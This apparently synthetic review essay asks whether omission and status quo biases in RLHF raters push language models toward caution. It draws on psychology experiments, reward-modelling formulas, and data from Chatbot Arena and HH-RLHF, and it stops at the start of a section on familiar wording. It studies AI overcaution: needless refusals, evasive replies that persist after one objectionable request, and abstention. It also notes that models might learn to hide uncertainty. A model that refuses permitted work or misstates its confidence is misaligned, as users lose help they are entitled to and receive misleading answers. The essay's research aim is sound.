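# Status quo and omission bias in human feedback and its effect on learned model behavior

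## The two biases and how human judgements train a model

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or to avoid acting for that reason. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state. Psychologists and economists have studied both since the 1980s, mostly with questionnaires about vaccines, investments and job offers. The biases matter for AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. If those people judge a harmful answer more harshly than a refusal that leaves somebody without help they needed, the model could learn the same bias. It might then refuse too much, advise people to do nothing, or stick to familiar answers.

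That is a hypothesis about a chain of steps, the first of which is a person comparing two answers. Researchers have measured several of the steps separately, but no controlled study appears to have followed omission bias through all of them.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model that has learned to answer questions from a large body of text and then from example answers. A rater (a person who compares or scores model answers) reads a prompt and two of the model's answers, then marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model that scores any answer, then trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

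Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An answer can win without being right, because it only has to beat the one beside it. A refusal can therefore win against a poor answer and lose against a careful one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, and early work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it, so a slight preference for a refusal counts as much as a judgement that the alternative is dangerous.

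The model that scores answers is the reward model. It usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, raters are predicted to choose either answer with equal probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Some versions multiply the difference by a rationality parameter, κ, which describes how closely choices follow the underlying reward. Raters nearly always pick the higher-scoring answer when κ is large,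 and choose almost at random when it is near zero.

Suppose somebody asks whether to take a missed dose of medicine, and the model produces one helpful answer and one refusal. On quality alone, the helpful answer deserves a score of 2 and the refusal a score of 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the refusal should win 27 comparisons in 100. If raters also favor refusals for reasons other than quality, the refusal might win 38 in 100. The fitted gap then shrinks to 0.5, because σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and half a point of the refusal's score comes from the raters' bias. Unbiased raters would make the same choices if the refusal deserved a score of 1.5, so the fitting step cannot remove the bias.

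In the last step the developer trains the original model, which engineers call the policy, to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only reliable for text that resembles what raters compared, and a policy that moves far enough from the starting model will produce strange answers with high scores. When β is small, the policy moves a long way toward whatever the reward model favors, so a modest offset in the scores can cause a large change in behavior.

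Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so a bias in the raters' choices still affects the trained policy.

Raters' habits reach finished models. Lambert lists several that can, including judging an answer by its opening, preferring longer answers, and preferring answers that agree with the user. Lambert's examples don't include omission bias or status quo bias. Many projects also use AI systems as judges because human comparisons are expensive. Developers have not disclosed the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models.

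### How the biases come apart

In everyday talk, people don't distinguish omission bias and status quo bias from each other or from the default effect, which is the tendency to choose an option more often when it takes effect if they do nothing. In most real decisions, all three favor the same option.

Suppose a patient has taken drug X for years and drug Y would be about as good. If the pharmacy renews X automatically, X is both the status quo and the default, and keeping it takes no action, so we cannot tell why a patient stays on it. If the pharmacy instead announces that it will switch everyone to Y next month unless they call, status quo bias favors calling to keep X, while the default effect and any reluctance to act favor letting the switch happen. Now suppose the patient calls, stays on X, and has a side effect that was equally likely with Y. A relative who thinks this is worse than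 if the patient had not called and had the same side effect on Y is showing omission bias, even though the relative had no choice to make and no default to follow.

The relative's position is similar to a rater's, because raters mostly judge what somebody else, here a model, did or declined to do. Unlike the two biases, the default effect describes what people choose without explaining why. Some people, for example, accept a preset option because they take it as advice. Action bias is the opposite tendency, a preference for acting whatever the outcome.

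### The founding experiments

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron gave the best-known demonstration of omission bias in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Subjects imagined that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov later reported in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) that most answers were well below 9 in 10,000. Among the reluctant subjects, the average was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

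Subjects became more reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine deaths would fall on a particular risk group, with the overall probability unchanged and no test for membership available. Telling them that the deaths from the disease would fall on a risk group did not affect their tolerance for the vaccine.

Vaccination is a loaded subject, and the question involves arithmetic with tiny probabilities. Spranca, Minsk and Baron used simpler stories in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991). In one, a club tennis player named John wants to beat a famous opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings, John recommends the salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent orders the dressing without being prompted, and John could warn him but says nothing. The researchers showed 57 students the endings side by side and had them rate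 John's immorality and write out their reasons. Thirty-seven of them (65%) rated the silence as less bad than the recommendation, and one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or says nothing; 68% rated saying nothing as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. Among students who saw a difference, it averaged about 28 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the students saw no difference.

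Another experiment in the series is closer to what a rater does with medical advice. Forty-eight subjects rated two options for an infected patient. Doing nothing carried a 20% chance of brain damage, and treatment a 15% chance. Control cases swapped the two risks. Across all cases, treatment scored 16 points lower than inaction on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference in risk had a much larger effect. A physician who treated at the lower risk averaged about 53, and one who did nothing in the same case averaged about −38. Only 13% of comparisons favored the more harmful inaction, against 2% that favored the more harmful treatment. The bias therefore shifted ratings but seldom changed which option subjects rated higher. In a system that records only wins and losses, a shift of that size would mostly affect the result when the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

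The bias also depended on whether the result was good or bad. Subjects gave harmful acts extra blame but did not reliably give helpful acts extra credit. In a story about a runaway train, Spranca and colleagues found that 21 of 32 subjects ranked switching the train toward three workers as worse than letting it roll toward three, and none ranked it better. When the train ended up heading for two workers instead of three, ten subjects ranked switching it above letting it roll, and nine ranked it below.

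Two economists, Samuelson and Zeckhauser, named status quo bias and ran the first controlled tests of it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question described an inheritance from a great-uncle and four ways to invest it. In the neutral version, the money arrived as cash. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments, and the researchers told students that the tax and commission costs of changing were insignificant. The researchers rotated which investment was the current holding, and rotated the status quo option in the same way in questions about budgets, job offers and car colors.

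People chose most options most often when they were the status quo, less often on a neutral list, and least often when another option was the status quo. Pooling the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option which a share x of people would pick from a neutral list gets about 0.17 + 0.83x as the status quo, and 0.83x when another option is the status quo. An even split between two options becomes roughly 59 to 41. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets 38.5% and each of the others 20.5%. Unpopular options gained the most. No real money was at stake, and the results were less consistent than the equations suggest. The difference was significant at the lenient 10% level in only 31 of 54 cases, and when students chose between a tan and a white car, both colors did worse as the status quo.

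These experiments share a confound. Subjects could keep the inheritance where it was without acting, so those who did might have been attached to the current state or might have disliked acting. Ritov and Baron separated these explanations in 1992, in work they summarized two years later. When they told subjects that keeping the status quo required action and giving it up did not, subjects favored giving it up. When both options required action, the preference for the status quo disappeared. When both options led to something new, subjects still preferred inaction. Most of the apparent status quo bias was therefore omission bias.

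Omission bias explains most of status quo bias, but probably not all of it. In separate work, Maurice Schweitzer found status quo bias even when neither option was an omission, and in their 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov found an attachment to the status quo that did not depend on omission bias. There seem to be two effects, and the preference for inaction is often the larger. Raters' preference for refusals and their preference for familiar answers could therefore have different sources and need different tests.

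### How large the effects are, and how well they hold up

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 omission bias effects from 21 samples. The average effect was g = 0.45, meaning that ratings of acts and omissions differed by a little under half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly drawn judgement of a harmful act is harsher than a randomly drawn judgement of a harmful omission about 62 times in 100. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and tests for publication bias gave mixed results, so the true average could be quite small. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Rating work resembles both, because a rater judges someone else's conduct by choosing between two answers.

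Critics had doubted that a general omission bias exists. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), disputed that the vaccine studies were evidence for one. One objection to the studies' methods was that the effect might depend on showing people the act and the omission together, which invites them to distinguish between the two. Jamison, Yay and Feldman tested this in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) by rerunning the tennis and witness stories with 313 online workers, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and assigned it more responsibility.

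They also rated the act as more intentional, although Spranca and colleagues had tried to hold intention constant. If people who see only one ending infer that staying silent is less deliberate, part of the gap reflects a belief about the actor, and that part would be reasonable if the belief were true. Whether and when the remaining preference is an error is a separate dispute.

The bias does not always favor omission. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), Baron and Ritov examined reports that people sometimes show a bias toward action, and a suggestion by Prentice and Koehler that people may partly be favoring whatever is normal. That suggestion could weaken the hypothesis about refusals. A chatbot normally answers, so a rater who favors what is normal might well penalize a refusal.

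*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 311 and 316 participants, that repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions. The experiments found strong support for status quo bias in the questions about budgets, investments and college jobs, but no substantial support in the one about car colors, where the original results were also uneven.

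Default effects are larger on average and far less predictable. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare choices when people had to opt out of an option with choices when they had to opt in. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, and for yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. Opt-in is itself a default, so this is a bigger contrast than default against neutral. The effect was significantly positive in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and negative in two. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation. Because the effects vary so much, the average is a poor guide to any new setting, including rating work.

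Time pressure seems to account for some of the spread. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) reported four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which short decision times increased the advantage of a default. The advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these effects, and they can operate together. They also carry over to rating work unequally well.

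Perceived causation is the explanation of omission bias in moral judgements with the most direct support. People tend to see an act as causing a harm, and an omission as letting some other cause produce it. In a study by Spranca and colleagues, 22 of the 26 subjects who showed omission bias in the tennis story and gave a clear answer thought that John did more to cause the stomach ache by recommending the dressing, and that this justified their different moral ratings. Nine of the 15 who showed no bias thought the causal roles were equal and gave that as their reason. People may produce such reasons after the fact, but Jamison and colleagues found the same link with a numerical scale. Their participants saw acts as more causal than omissions, and those who saw more causation also saw more immorality. This mechanism does not require a personal stake, so a rater could see a harmful answer as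 the cause of an injury but attribute an injury that follows a refusal to the illness.

Anticipated regret is a more doubtful explanation. On this account, a bad result hurts more when it comes from one's own action, because it is easy to imagine having left things alone. Baron and Ritov described two investors who end up with the same disappointing profit, one by switching shares and one by keeping them, and 42 of 62 students said the investor who kept them felt better. When the shared result was the better of the two possible ones, answers leaned towards the investor who had switched. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, connected regret to choices. Their subjects tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would later find out what had happened. However, Jamison and colleagues found slightly more regret for inaction than for action in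 the tennis and witness stories. Those stories concern people who wanted the harm, so "regret" there may mean remorse. A rater also rarely learns what became of the person who asked, which should weaken regret as a motive.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could explain both biases if people compare every option with what happens when they do nothing. Deaths from the vaccine would then count as losses and the flu deaths it prevents as gains, so each vaccine death would weigh more than each death prevented. Baron and Ritov cite vaccine research in which omission bias fell sharply when subjects learned that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway. The bias presumably fell because there were no longer two separate groups of deaths to trade off. Loss aversion does not easily explain the subjects who accepted no vaccine risk at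 all, since they would have to give the prevented deaths no weight.

Effort is the most ordinary explanation. Changing course takes work, and so does thinking about whether to change. But effort cannot be the only explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs in the inheritance question and their subjects could pick any option with one tick. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when people read them as a recommendation or as something they already had, and did not single out ease in the same way. Effort may matter more in rating work than it did in the questionnaires. A rater can check a two-line refusal at a glance, while a page of medical advice takes time to verify and may contain a mistake that the rater would have to answer for.

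## Whether raters prefer refusals to answers

A rater who compares a refusal with a helpful answer must click to choose either one. Neither is the status quo, and neither takes effect if the rater does nothing. The closest a rater can come to an omission is the tie button that some rating systems offer. The inaction that matters here is the model's, so the most relevant experiments are those in which people judge someone else's conduct, such as those with the stories about the tennis player and the witness.

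A chatbot's refusal is an unusual kind of omission because it is explicit and often comes with a reason, whereas John says nothing in the tennis story. This leaves little doubt that withholding help was deliberate, so any part of the bias that comes from seeing omissions as less intentional might shrink when raters judge refusals.

### Reasons to expect either result

Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller they can take with a cold medicine. One answer gives a dose, and the other tells them to ask a pharmacist. If the dose is too high, the rater can point to the sentence that would cause the injury. If the pharmacy is shut and the person guesses wrongly, the rater won't see what happened, and most raters would probably blame the guess rather than the refusal. This difference in perceived causation is the best reason to expect raters to favor refusals. Raters may also worry about how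 their own work will be judged, since a supervisor is more likely to object to a dangerous dose than to a needless refusal.

There are good reasons to expect raters to prefer answers to refusals. A refusal doesn't do what the person asked, and developers usually ask raters to consider helpfulness. Chatbots normally answer, so raters who favor what is normal should dislike refusals too. People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person for failing to act.

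Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested that last idea in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). Participants read about a runaway train that was about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in another version a robot, could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one. Participants expected the switch more strongly from the robot than from the repairman, and they blamed the robot more when it didn't act. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action and blamed a human more for action than for inaction. This reversal appeared when participants saw a mechanical-looking robot, but not when they saw a humanoid one. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz reported in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021) that Japanese participants also blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene.

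These experiments didn't test how people judge machines when the harms are equal. Four people died if the robot did nothing and one died if it acted, so participants who blamed it for inaction may have expected a machine to save as many lives as possible. They also knew exactly what harm inaction would cause, which a rater reading a refusal usually doesn't. The robot studies are a reason to doubt that people judge chatbots with the same omission bias they apply to other people, but evidence about how raters judge refusals has to come from their ratings.

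### Refusals lose votes in Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people enter any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt.

Pasch sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks an ability or a piece of information, such as today's gold price. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, it mentions the same kind of limit but still attempts the task. All other answers count as normal. To train a program to sort them, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found them in about 6,700 comparisons, and labeled 3,500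 of the answers by hand. The program matched 88% of the hand labels that Pasch had kept out of its training, and then sorted the full set. GPT-4-turbo, as a second labeler, matched the hand labels moderately well (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a review of 50 disagreements, the hand label was judged correct in 49, though Pasch doesn't mention an independent reviewer.

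Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16%, and normal answers won 36%. The last column gives the win rate against normal answers.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
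| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of their comparisons and technical refusals about 26%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to average score gaps of about 1.9 and 1.1 in favor of the other answer. A reward model trained on these votes would tend to give refusals low scores.

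Refusals also differ from other answers in length and in which models produce them. Pasch therefore ran regressions that controlled for the two models, the length of both answers, their similarity to the prompt, and the type of answer the opponent gave. The penalty was about 37 percentage points for ethical refusals and 21 for technical ones. This is larger than in the raw win rates, probably because refusals often face other refusals, which raises their raw win rates.

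Arena voters' preference for answers over refusals doesn't by itself show a bias against refusals, because a refusal also gives the voter less. An unbiased voter who wanted a poem would vote for the poem over a refusal. Arena voters may even have some omission bias, and refusals would do worse still without it. But the votes do rule out a preference for refusals strong enough to outweigh the loss of an answer.

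The difference between ethical and technical refusals is harder to explain by lost help, since both leave the task undone. Pasch suggests that a technical refusal sounds like an ordinary limitation, while an ethical one sounds like a judgement of the person asking. That is plausible, but the prompts also differ. When a model declines to write a rude joke, its opponent can often write one, but when it declines to give today's gold price, its opponent may well lack the price too, and a voter may notice if the opponent invents one.

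The boundary between the two types is also blurry. For *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), four people independently sorted 501 refusals into finer categories, some for things a model cannot do and others for things it should not do. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. Von Recum and colleagues deliberately picked varied and unusual examples, so everyday refusals are probably easier to sort. Still, many refusals give no reason, so the person sorting them has to guess it from the prompt. Sorting errors would tend to make Pasch's two types look more alike than they are.

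Ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. In the regressions, disclaimers were associated with a drop of only about 7 points. Arena voters seem to mind a warning much less than getting no answer.

### What softens the penalty

Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, although the estimate is imprecise. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, the increase with similarity was 2.5 points, and length made no significant difference. Pasch interprets this as a preference for refusals that engage with the request. Longer refusals may also contain something useful, such as an alternative, since refusals that offered to help with something else were still counted as refusals.

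Voters' tolerance of refusals also depended on the request. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content, among other things. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts, which included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of those prompts won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. With ties excluded, the win rate was roughly 11% for unflagged prompts and 20% for flagged ones, so voters usually chose the other answer even when the prompt was flagged.

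Pasch also reports results by kind of content, with win rates of 15% for illegal activity, 17% for hate and 5% for sexual or violent content. These figures are less reliable. The hate category had only 41 refusals, and the published results for sexual and violent prompts are identical in every column despite very different numbers of cases. The same is true of the two categories for illegal content. This looks like a copying error, though it could be a coincidence of rounding and overlap.

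Other analyses of Arena votes have similar results. *EvalTree* (2025) looks at pairs in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged one answer as toxic and not the other. The unflagged answer was often a refusal. Voters preferred the flagged answer 51% of the time and the unflagged answer 28% of the time, and called the rest ties. The tool misses a good deal of toxic text, so some of the unflagged answers were probably toxic too.

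Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, started without any hypothesis about refusals. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of answers by a few recurring differences between them, and had a language model put those differences into words. Then they estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. In the Arena data, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. They read the pairs in which this difference was most pronounced and found that the refusal was usually right and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer, so the penalty isn't only a reaction to needless caution.

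Arena voters choose their own prompts, which complicates any estimate of how much users dislike refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) accounts for this with a discrete choice model, a tool economists use to study shopping and travel. Such models give each option a value based on its features plus a random part, and assume that people pick the option with the highest value. The Bradley–Terry formula is a simple example. In Kireyev and Vitorino's model, users choose whether to make a safe or a risky request and which language model gives the best response, knowing that it might refuse.

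One study found that companies' proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more. It estimated that the proprietary models' stricter moderation lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests, and that forcing all models to refuse alike could increase the proprietary models' dominance. Weaker models can compete this way only if some users will accept lower quality to avoid refusals. The people who see refusals are also not a random sample of users, because those who make risky requests see more of them and presumably want an answer more than most.

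Refusals seem to matter less in ordinary conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines how people react to answers in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of real chats. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate was about the same whether users reacted well, badly or not at all. Most complaints were about poor answers. Users tended to praise a model when it went along with an inappropriate request, but often to get it to go further, and that kind of praise is a poor guide to what they think a good answer is.

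### Raters who rewarded evasive answers

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which gave crowdworkers two rating tasks. In one, they asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful answer, and the developers treated the other answer as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, as von Recum and colleagues point out.

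In the second task, a refusal could win even if nobody liked it, as long as the other answer was more harmful. The task also resembled the omission bias experiments, because raters had to pick the worse conduct. A refusal that leaves somebody without help would rarely look worse, since raters don't see the harm that follows.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and another group of colleagues reported that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. This was the developers' own diagnosis of their data, and they didn't support it with a win rate like Pasch's.

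Bai and colleagues also changed the instructions for the new comparisons, telling raters to prefer thoughtful harmless answers, which engage with the request and explain the objection, over evasive ones. In the first paper, an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far better on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. The gap was smaller in the second paper, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the new instruction was the reason. If so, a sentence or two of guidance was enough to change how raters judged evasive answers. However, the papers also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test the instruction separately.

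The assistants of 2022 were much less capable than today's, and developers have since written far more detailed rules about when a model should refuse. But Anthropic released the comparisons as HH-RLHF, and researchers still train and test models on them, so we can check the diagnosis against the data.

Movva and colleagues applied their method to HH-RLHF and found that complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points, the reverse of what they found in the Arena data. But the raters did not favor evasion in general. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question also lost 14 points, and answers that gave direct advice instead of asking for clarification gained 7. The answers differed on deflection in 23% of pairs and on compliance with violent or illegal requests in 9%. These are correlations, and they leave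 much of the HH-RLHF raters' behavior unexplained. The differences that the method found captured only about 30% of what a reward model could predict about their choices, compared with 93% for Arena.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. It compared an open-source reward model before and after training that added HH-RLHF. The later version rewarded refusals more, as would be expected if the raters had favored refusals of harmful requests.

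### A claim that refusals make no difference

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, reached a different conclusion from the same dataset. They reported that refusals made up about 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers, and concluded that refusing by itself has little influence on preference.

If the rates were right, the conclusion would nearly follow. Pairs in which both answers are refusals, or neither is, add the same amount to both rates, so the rates can be equal only if raters chose the refusal in exactly half of the pairs in which only one answer is a refusal. But the rates are hard to believe. Pasch classified about 6% of Arena answers as refusals, and although HH-RLHF contains many more attempts to provoke a model, at least half of it is ordinary requests for help. Oprea and Bâra print three sample pairs from the dataset, and none of the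 six final replies plainly declines the request. One contains the words "No, sorry!" and another says "I don't think I can do this for you exactly", then suggests a prank.

The paper never describes how its refusal detector works. If it searches for apologetic phrases, it would flag replies like these two. It may also have searched whole conversations instead of final replies. Revel and colleagues note that most of the text in a chosen entry and its rejected counterpart is identical, because both include the conversation up to the last reply. The average lengths that Oprea and Bâra give, 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, look more like those of whole conversations than of final replies. A detector that ran on whole conversations would flag both entries whenever the model had apologized earlier, so the two rates would be almost equal whatever the raters preferred.

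Even a perfect detector could give equal rates for HH-RLHF as a whole, because refusals might have lost with raters looking for help about as often as they won with raters looking for harm. The 72–73% figure is therefore not good evidence that raters are indifferent to refusals.

### When the model doesn't know

A model that abstains says "I don't know" to a factual question, without objecting to the request on ethical grounds. The evidence suggests that raters are not comfortable with abstention. If they had a general preference for inaction, they should be fairly comfortable with it, especially when the alternative is a false answer.

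*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) describes a study in which 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI system's responses. Some responses were correct and others were hallucinations, plausible but false answers that the researchers had prepared for the same questions. One group saw only these two kinds of response. Other groups also saw two or four abstentions, with or without a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and, for the answers, how accurate they thought each one was.

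Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least satisfied with abstentions. For a participant with average discomfort with uncertainty, answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than abstentions, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than hallucinations. Participants rated hallucinations about 0.8 points lower for accuracy, so they could partly tell the two apart. Doubts about an answer therefore lowered satisfaction much less than getting no answer did. However, nobody told participants which answers were false, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be wrong.

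Giving a reason for abstaining helped when abstentions were rare. When the system abstained in two of 18 responses, a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. When it abstained in four of 18, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Abstaining also did not increase trust in the system, since participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

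Yet people who had seen abstentions rated the system about the same overall as people who had seen none. Only people who were especially uncomfortable with uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. Developers usually train on judgements of single answers, so a reward model would learn from the low marks people gave each abstention but not from their tolerance of a system that sometimes abstains.

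The study has an advantage over the Arena votes because its participants marked abstentions down even though the system wasn't declining their own requests. But the questions were general knowledge, a wrong answer harmed no one, and "How satisfied are you?" prompts people to think about whether they got an answer. Nahar and colleagues might have gotten a different ranking if they had asked which response would do more harm to somebody who relied on it.

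Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which even partial expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's confidence in a language model's answers and their reliance on them. People may be right to rely less on a doubtful answer, and the same review mentions research in which people did not necessarily mind uncertainty from human advisers. The HH-RLHF raters' dislike of uncertainty is more worrying because developers use their ratings to train models. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from these ratings to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the raters may only have wanted an answer when one was available.

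On contentious topics, raters may prefer answers that engage with the question without taking a side. Movva and colleagues also examined PRISM, a dataset for which people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion with 21 models. Answers that declined to express a personal opinion lost 14 points, and answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8. Neutral and formal answers gained 9, and answers that addressed an abortion question with substantive information gained 11.

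The participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment gave better marks to true answers, so their penalty for abstention may not be an action bias. They may value information, even uncertain information, more than the experimenters do.

### How far role, instructions and prompts explain the difference

Arena voters usually want the answer the model refused to give, so a refusal hurts them immediately, while the harm from a dangerous answer would mostly fall on somebody else. In Bai and colleagues' second task, raters also wrote their own prompts, but only to see whether the model would misbehave, so they lost nothing when it refused. Whether raters prefer refusals therefore probably depends on whether they want the answer, not on who wrote the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nahar and colleagues' participants didn't need the answers either.

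Instructions to raters differ just as much. Arena asks voters to choose the better answer and lets them decide what "better" means. The red-teaming task asked raters to choose the more harmful answer, which directs attention to the harm an answer might cause and away from the harm that not answering might cause. The revised instructions in *Constitutional AI* are the closest thing to a test of whether instructions matter. They seem to have led raters to value evasive answers less, while the raters' role stayed much the same.

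The type of prompt seems to explain less by itself. In Arena, where raters' role and instructions stay fixed, refusals won a larger share of the decided votes on flagged prompts than on unflagged ones, but still only about one in five. If dangerous prompts alone made raters favor refusals, we would expect a majority. In HH-RLHF, raters' preferences do seem to reverse with the prompt, since they disliked deflection in general but favored refusals of violent or illegal requests. But most of the dangerous prompts there came from people instructed to look for harm, so the prompt and the instructions changed together.

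My reading of this record would be too confident if it assigned shares to each factor.

No study here gave the same pairs of answers to people with different roles and different instructions, so the effects of role and instructions can't be separated.

A more basic problem is that unbiased raters could have produced both results. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were responses to prompts that had not been flagged, so many were probably needless, and voters who chose the other answer in those cases were right. In safety labeling, the alternative to the refusal was often dangerous, and raters who then preferred the refusal were also right. To detect omission bias, researchers would need pairs in which the refusal does about as much harm as the flawed answer, as it might in the painkiller example. The medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues suggests that the bias matters mostly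 in such close cases, and overall win rates provide very little evidence about them.

A model can also answer partially, giving general information but leaving out the dangerous details. Pasch's results for disclaimers suggest that voters accept something like this fairly readily. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that reward models currently undervalue such partial compliance. If raters seldom see a good partial answer, developers can't tell from their choices between full answers and flat refusals how they would have judged one.

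*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction, so the noise in their labels doesn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size could hide a modest preference for refusals or create the appearance of one.

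## Whether raters prefer familiar answers and preset options

Raters could make a model more conservative without ever comparing a refusal with an answer. They might prefer familiar wording, leave a preset label unchanged, or avoid choosing between two answers. All three can look like caution, but they have different causes and affect the data differently. A rater who prefers familiar wording has judged the text, while one who leaves a preset label in place may not have. A rater who presses "tie" has declined to say which answer is better.

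### Familiar wording

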